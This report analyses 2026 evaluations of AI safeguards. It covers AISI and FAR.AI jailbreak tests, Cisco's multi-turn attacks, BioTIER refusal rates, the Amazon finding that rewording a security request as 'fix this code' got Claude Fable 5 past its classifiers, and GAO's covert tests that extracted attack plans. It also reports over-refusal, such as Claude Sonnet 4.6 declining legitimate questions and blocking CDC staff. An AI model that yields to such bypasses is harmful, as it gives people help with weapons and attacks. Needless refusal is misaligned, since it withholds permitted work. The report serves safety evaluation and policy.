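A chatbot is in some ways easier to attack than a vault, because software can make many attempts with little effort and a successful attacker can share the method. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AISI test in which a system refused a dangerous request, then gave step-by-step instructions after thousands of automated attempts. A single success in thousands is a serious failure if one answer is enough to hurt someone, but if an attacker needs many answers, it matters more whether the developer would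 have banned the account long before the attempt that worked.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's best-known result compares two systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. With the older system this took 10 minutes, because the expert could use a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked 98% of the time. With the newer one, the expert had to invent an attack, which took more than seven hours and worked 89% of the time.

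The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold improvement in safeguards between model generations. This is good evidence that developers can make safeguards much harder to break, but it covers only two systems, too few to establish an industry average. AISI didn't name the systems, so readers can't compare the result with either developer's claims.

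Other comparisons in AISI's report suggest uneven progress. One recent model took an expert 30 minutes to jailbreak on biological misuse, while a recent model from another company took more than ten times as long. Within a single model, an expert needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for another type of harmful request. A developer may therefore be right about its biological safeguards even if its safeguards against other misuse are weak.

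More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI concluded that robustness depended mostly on how much work developers had put into their defences. AISI has contributed to that work through biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, which it says revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

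The forbidden information AISI extracted with jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given. This makes the results more worrying than the number of answers alone would suggest, though AISI cautions that a novice might not be able to use the information.

Whether seven hours of resistance is adequate depends on the attacker. A government or a well-funded criminal group could easily pay an expert for a day. AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack, and OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons concerns novices. But a novice who can copy an expert's published jailbreak doesn't need to develop one, so the developer also has to find and block new attacks quickly.

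### GPT-5.5 and the version nobody could check

AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5 is easier to compare with a developer's claims, because AISI named the model. OpenAI supplied the malicious cyber queries, so it would have little basis for calling them harmless. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that made the model produce prohibited content for every query, including when it worked as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The attack took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

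OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying whether the changes worked in the final version. The test is therefore strong evidence that a skilled attacker could defeat the earlier safeguards in less than a day, but it doesn't show whether the final ones were adequate.

For a proper check, AISI would have had to let its experts look for new jailbreaks as well as repeat the old one. If OpenAI had blocked only that attack, the repeat would fail even if an expert could find a new one in another six hours.

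AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and countered each reported attack, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

In the *GPT-5.6* system card, OpenAI described its safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. It had used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI's results show that even an automated search this large can miss attacks that a few experts find in hours, but they do not contradict OpenAI's claim, which concerns how hard it tried.

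### What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, tried to compare the leading developers' safeguards on a common scale. In July 2026 it published the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four flagship models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers built 1,500 attacks by combining known elements, mostly from public sources. Software chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

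The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests that AI models had generated, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Outside experts reviewed half of them. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per subject. If an attack worked on at least half of the eight, they tried it on 24 new requests in that subject, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 in at least one subject.

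| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were too, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model.

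Errors in grading probably made these counts too low. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. When the team checked 600 responses by hand, it found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates applied to every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% mark.

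The dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay, because they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were correct, and some may have been useless. They argue that this is unlikely to explain such large differences between models, partly because recent research suggests that jailbreaks now barely reduce the quality of capable models' answers.

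FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 extracted harmful information in every subject tested. In the technical report, however, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one subject, and none of the expert's attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. Ten had been universal for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, so xAI seems to have strengthened its biological safeguards while leaving others weak.

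This affects whether the result contradicts the limit xAI set in 2025, of answering fewer than 5% of restricted queries. Grok 4.5 was released after xAI set that limit, and FAR.AI assembled its own set of requests. Still, dozens of attacks that work at least 75% of the time are hard to reconcile with the limit, unless it no longer applies or covers only a few subjects, such as biology.

The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes less close to contradicting the developer's claims. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had judged the model to be below the company's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The case for releasing the model therefore did not depend entirely on safeguards against those weapons. A jailbreak would undermine that case more seriously if the model's answers were good enough to cast doubt on the judgement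 about its capability.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard requiring reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that nobody can reliably use a known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks to get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that a model that fails this standard lacks protections other companies already use. That is a fair reason to criticise its developer, but few developers have promised to match their competitors' safeguards, so failing the standard doesn't in itself break a promise.

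Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release. This work gives FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, an interest in developers taking such tests seriously. The two also write that non-disclosure agreements stop some researchers from publishing jailbreaks, and that others fear punishment for breaking developers' usage policies. Published results may therefore understate how often outsiders succeed.

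### When testers find nothing

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had found several for GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI had countered the reported attacks by then, but the tests also differed. FAR.AI used fixed attacks in ordinary chats, without adapting them to the model's responses, whereas AISI's attacks also worked on long tasks in which the model used tools. A model that resists hundreds of common attacks can still be jailbroken by an expert who studies it for a few hours.

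A test that finds no jailbreaks can rule out only a little. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours attacking a model and find no universal jailbreak. If people like them find such jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000*r*), which is about 5% when *r* is 0.003. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours.

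A rate of 3 per 1,000 hours would mean one universal jailbreak every 333 hours on average, or just over four working days for ten people working 40 hours a week. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 hours without a success isn't enough to show that.

The calculation also assumes that attackers resemble the testers and have the same tools and access. More skilled attackers might find jailbreaks much faster, while novices might never find one. The rate will probably change over time, since people learn from failed attempts and developers change their defences. A developer that cites hours of unsuccessful testing should say who tested the model, what access they had and whether they could adapt their attacks.

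By the same formula, finding no universal jailbreak among FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks generated the same way would work. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of attack, which is why FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Claude Fable 5's clean result likewise can't settle the separate dispute over what Amazon found about that model's safeguards.

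### Fifteen models under repeated pressure

Many published attack success rates come from tests that give the model only one prompt. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, compares such tests with longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to the model. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows some of the results.

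| Model | Success rate with one prompt | Success rate over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally robust in the first column, but in longer conversations, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded half as often when it was set to reason through a problem before answering. A customer who chose the faster setting, without reasoning, could have had a much less safe product under nearly the same name.

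Longer conversations did not always produce more harmful answers. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had one of the higher rates of harmful answers to single prompts but the lowest rate over several turns. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the prompts may partly explain the change in each model's rate. Conley and Chang also chose many prompts because they were likely to work, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

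Conley and Chang's range of 8% to 88% covers harmful requests of all kinds, although The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* presented it as a result about biological weapons. With single prompts, attacks succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. In the longer conversations, most categories had only about five attacks per model, far too few to give a reliable rate for any one subject.

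The Next Web also repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. That would be a significant finding about those models. The 88%, however, is Grok's score across every subject in the test, with reasoning turned off, so it is not a measure of biological risk.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product may add. A developer that relies on filters to block weapons questions could accept every number in the table and still call its safeguards adequate. The results do more to weaken a claim based on how well a model refuses single prompts.

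### The cost of refusing too much

A model could get a perfect score on all these tests by refusing every request, which would make it useless. BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio, therefore also measures how often models answer legitimate questions. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, of which a model should refuse 398 and answer 144. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, without jailbreaks, and used three other AI models to judge whether each response was a refusal.

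The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous requests. Attackers would rarely need a jailbreak for models at the low end of that range. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the legitimate questions, while most of the models answered more than 98%.

Most of the legitimate questions that the Claude models refused were close to dangerous subjects, so the figures overstate the problem for someone studying ordinary biology. Researchers who work on dangerous diseases are more likely to ask such questions. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

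Stronger safeguards don't always block this many legitimate requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous requests in May 2026 and 73.5% on 2 July, after Google changed its safeguards, but it still answered almost all the legitimate ones. SecureBio argues in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that a clearer line between dangerous and harmless knowledge would further reduce the conflict between blocking dangerous requests and answering legitimate ones. GPT-5.5's score, however, fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over a similar period.

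BioTIER and FAR.AI's leaderboard can give very different impressions of the same model. On BioTIER, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. One likely reason is that FAR.AI tried to choose requests with little or no legitimate use, while BioTIER's dangerous requests include 149 about misusable research that SecureBio would let verified scientists discuss. OpenAI may have decided to answer some of these for everyone. That may be unwise, but answers that OpenAI's policy permits don't show that its safeguards failed.

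Developers can also use the benchmark to make a modest score look good. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests, the second-best result among the 13 models compared. Marshall and colleagues had found eight versions of Claude that refused more than 90%, so a high rank depends heavily on which other models are included.

Most of the 52 models answered every dangerous question on one subject, which Marshall and colleagues kept secret for safety. The four most cautious models refused about 95% of dangerous requests overall, but they also failed to refuse many on this subject. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests on average could therefore still give an attacker nearly everything they ask for on one subject.

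Attackers can also switch between models. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests. Marshall and colleagues combined the July results for four leading closed models and found that about 60% of the requests got an answer from at least one of them. Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the others had all refused. Anthropic's safeguards may work as intended without stopping a determined person from getting an answer elsewhere. How much that answer helps depends on its quality, which BioTIER doesn't measure.

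## Did the Amazon finding show that Claude Fable 5's safeguards had failed?

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to do security work that it would normally refuse. Within days, the US government restricted the model and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. No other outside test has had such large consequences. The finding shows that Fable 5's safeguards missed one kind of request. There is no good public evidence that this gap gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models, but Anthropic supplied much of the evidence that it didn't.

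### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as having the strongest cyber capabilities in the world. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and was available only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 prevented the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

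Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called these safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and gave several results in support. Outside researchers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though that doesn't rule out similar researchers finding one every few hundred hours on average. An unnamed partner had tested Fable 5 on harmful cyber requests in single exchanges, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. The classifiers also kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking benchmarks, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test.

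Anthropic also acknowledged that probably nobody can prevent universal jailbreaks completely, which implies that narrow ones were likely too. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. It also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's model card, that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. AISI's result is arguably more worrying than anything known about Amazon's finding.

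### What the Amazon researchers did

Most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave Moussouris a copy, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

By her account, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The planted flaws are the better test because they can't have appeared in a model's training data. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

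Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris may have been describing the same thing, since testing a fix often means triggering the flaw. Such a script could help a defender confirm that a patch works, or give an attacker a starting point for an attack. Anthropic's first public statement, on 12 June, mentioned the flaws but not the exploit.

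Neither account gives the number of attempts, how often the method worked or how long the researchers took to find it, so the result can't be compared with AISI's figures in hours or FAR.AI's in dollars. Amazon did not confirm that it had done the testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate, but it also sells its own competing models.

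### From a phone call to a worldwide suspension

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed people could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

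On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but did not explain the threat. Early that evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give access without a licence to any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

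Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. In July the head of the bureau responsible told a House committee that the restrictions had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The order and its withdrawal are therefore both weak evidence of how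 serious the finding was.

### What did the government think Amazon had found?

Officials described a much more dangerous finding than Moussouris and Anthropic did. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they were concerned that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, argued that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

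If Amazon's method really made Fable 5 do everything that Mythos 5 could, it was a universal cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic's most important claim had held for about two days. But neither Sacks nor the officials quoted by Fox Business gave test results to support this, and Moussouris described a much narrower method. The other five companies may have found something worse, but none of these reports describes what they found. Officials may also have had another reason to act. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

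The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. Sacks wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. A writer for Lawfare thought the company "blew them off". Anthropic may well have handled the government badly, but a company can respond badly to a minor problem, so its response is weak evidence about the safeguards.

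### What did outside experts think?

Moussouris argued that Fable 5 had found flaws, fixed them and tested the fixes, as defenders need a model to do. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and nobody without the report can check her reading of it.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could review code much as Fable 5 had for Amazon. Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report, so their letter is weak evidence about what Amazon had found, though it is good evidence that many experts considered this kind of work ordinary.

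Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this. CAISI may have been unable to publish its own findings, because officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Outsiders can't give CAISI's verdict much weight without knowing what it tried, or for how long. The verdict also doesn't directly contradict the NSA's view, since a skilled team can sometimes get past very strong safeguards.

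Amazon's public position changed little after the models returned. Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had helped improve Fable 5's protections. She believed that the new version did not give adversaries significant new security capabilities, but she did not say whether the old version had.

### Could weaker models do the same?

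Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. It also said that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If so, an attacker would have gained almost nothing by getting these answers from Fable 5.

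Anthropic did not report how many attempts or hints each model had, and no outsider has published a replication of the comparison. Still, the result is plausible, because many models can find simple, known flaws.

If the researchers tried their technique only on easy flaws, weaker models would match Fable 5's results whether or not the technique could unlock stronger capabilities. Anthropic wrote that the technique had not exposed any capabilities unique to Mythos. That may be true of the results in the report, but the technique might still expose such capabilities when used on harder flaws. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't. If Fable 5 found them when asked to fix the code, the officials would have been at least partly right, but if its classifiers stopped it, Anthropic's case would be much stronger.

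### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the researchers had bypassed blocks only on requests in its safety margin, not on dangerous ones. The safety margin consists of the many requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless. It blocks them because classifiers make mistakes, so one that tried to block only dangerous requests would let some of those through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

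In early July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
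| Benign | Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

Most of the Amazon finding fits the last two rows, but the exploit demonstration is harder to place. Anthropic called the behaviour in the report routine defensive work, but its own list puts developing exploits in the high-risk category. The list makes an exception for flaws that other models can find, but not for exploits that other models can write. The safety margin is therefore a good answer to most of the finding, but not to the exploit demonstration, which sounds like the most dangerous part.

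The detailed list also came too late for outsiders to compare it with Amazon's result in June, although Anthropic had warned at launch that its safeguards would block some harmless requests. A developer that waits until after a jailbreak to decide which blocked requests are harmless can count almost any embarrassing result among them.

Anthropic's later decisions are consistent with its argument. In a document on Fable 5.1, a more capable successor, Anthropic wrote that the model would let all users look for flaws in source code. The company evidently came to consider this acceptable for the public, though that is not independent evidence that the activity was safe.

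### What did the fix achieve?

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic is the only source for both claims. They also cover only one technique, so they are weak evidence of how the classifier would handle the next unexpected wording.

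Even when safeguards block 99% of attempts, someone who keeps retrying may eventually get through unless monitoring catches them first. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days partly to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If the company was right about weaker models, the classifier blocked some useful help for defenders in order to keep attackers from getting help they could easily find elsewhere.

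### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks on 30 June and published a fuller draft in early July, with input from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It modelled the scale on the standard system for rating software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

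The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in Anthropic's July draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times more serious than the one before. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for example if the jailbreak reveals a severe new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If they score capability gain at zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

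The draft gives roughly these results for the Amazon finding, going by the accounts of Anthropic and Moussouris:

| Axis | What it measures | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of task it works on | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws, but probably not high |
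| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the method into an attack | Uncertain: the request was simple, but the scripts took several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | High, since the wording was ordinary and is now public |

On Anthropic's account, the finding rates CJS-0 regardless of its scores on the other three axes. If the method gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials feared, capability gain could score the maximum of 4, and the finding might rate as high or critical. The rating therefore depends on a comparison that only Anthropic has reported in any detail.

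### Should developers write the scale?

The scale would rate products made by the companies drafting it, among others, and some of their choices favor them. Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

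This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it could hide a growing problem. If several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because attackers could get the same help from the others, even though attackers have far more help than before.

The scale could also reward shallow testing, because a method tried only on easy flaws will score zero for capability gain even if it would work on hard ones. Assessors could avoid this by trying the method on harder targets before scoring it, but the draft doesn't require that.

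The draft doesn't name an independent body to do the scoring either. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA should reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate its severity. CNAS's scale also has four axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could use it. CNAS also treats help already available elsewhere as less severe, so the Amazon finding would probably get a low danger rating on its scale if Anthropic's comparison is right. The advantage of CNAS's proposal is that someone other than Anthropic would have made the comparison.

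Government assessors might not be more open. In June the public learned the NSA's view from unnamed sources and CAISI's from Anthropic. Agencies can also come under political pressure, so they would need to publish their methods before outsiders could trust the scores.

### Which launch claims did the finding contradict?

The finding is relevant to the claims in the launch post. It didn't contradict a formal determination about a cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

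The Amazon finding contradicts a broad reading of what Anthropic wrote about its classifiers. The company designed them to cover exploitation and other offensive work, and reported that they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking benchmarks. That result may be correct, since nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. But it didn't mean that Fable 5 wouldn't help to find or exploit flaws, and an ordinary rewording was enough to show this.

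The Amazon finding does not contradict the claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak, because Moussouris and Anthropic both describe a method that unlocked one kind of work. AISI's partial success came closer to refuting that claim. The finding also does not contradict the partner's result of zero harmful answers, because that test covered different requests in single exchanges. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic also rejected a separate claim by the jailbreaker known as Pliny to have broken Fable 5.

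The finding comes closer to contradicting Anthropic's aim of making jailbreaks slow and costly, since Amazon reported it two days after the release and the rewording took almost no effort. But the launch post set that aim for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the strategy as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, which is compatible with a jailbreak that is easy but narrow.

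The claim that the safeguards were robust enough for a general release is the most important one, and the hardest to judge. If the method worked only on flaws that weaker models could also find, it is very weak evidence against the claim. If it also worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, Anthropic had given the public an ability it considered too dangerous for general release. The published accounts of Amazon's tests don't show which is true.

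## What have government auditors and journalists obtained from released chatbots?

US government auditors got the four most used AI platforms to plan bombings and attacks on the power grid, and reporters got several OpenAI models to give instructions for weapons. Neither group had special access, and both got past the safeguards with simple or widely known methods. Much of what they obtained falls outside the developers' safety frameworks, so it rarely contradicts a formal determination. It is better evidence of how well the companies enforce their own usage policies.

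### Four covert tests by congressional auditors

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to describe how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and harm the economy. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Covert tests of private products were somewhat unusual for GAO, which normally reviews the work of government, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

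After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: building a bomb to cause mass casualties and attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours, with a method and a specific location in a major US city. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time. One grid plan suggested a season, and the other gave no timing. During the test, every platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got around them each time with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

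One company later went through more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. The company said its model had given benign answers to a third of them, refused a third, and steered the rest towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told FedScoop that this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that investigators had still got the information they wanted.

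The company's figures for its three groups leave no share for harmful answers. Either a few harmful answers were lost in rounding, or some of the plan came from answers that the company counted as benign or redirected. In both cases, a low attack success rate would look more reassuring than it should.

### Would the plans have worked?

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

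GAO did not test every step because it first had to work out with experts which parts it could check safely. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that investigators also found mistakes, including roads in the wrong places in one case and physical obstacles at the target in another. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice such mistakes, so they don't make the plans useless, but they suggest that some of the details GAO couldn't check may also have been wrong.

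GAO acknowledges on the summary page of *Artificial Intelligence* that the information was not new, but argues that the platforms turned it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This claim of uplift may well be right, but GAO describes no comparison group that planned the same attacks with a search engine. The "weeks or months" figure therefore seems to be an estimate, and it is uncertain how much time a real attacker would save.

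Unlike GAO's test, a study Anthropic commissioned in spring 2025 had a comparison group. Groups of eight to ten people with no relevant scientific experience spent two days planning how to make or obtain a biological weapon, some with Claude Opus 4 and some with only the internet. According to NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), neither group produced a plan that would clearly cause mass casualties, but the one with Claude had an edge. GAO's test could not have detected such a difference, but it could show whether a customer could get that kind of help from the finished product, which Anthropic's study was not set up to measure.

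### How did the companies reply?

All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI told ABC that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT", and Google said GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, the current developer of Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

These replies may be true, but companies update chatbots so often that they could say the same about almost any outside test by the time it was published. All the published results come from the spring, so they can't show whether the updates helped. GAO could find out by rerunning the same scenarios on the current versions with the same effort.

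Anthropic replied in more detail. It accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously. But it said it could not verify GAO's findings, and it disputed the comparison between models. According to ABC News, GAO had shared its findings with the companies on request, so it isn't clear what else Anthropic needed to verify them.

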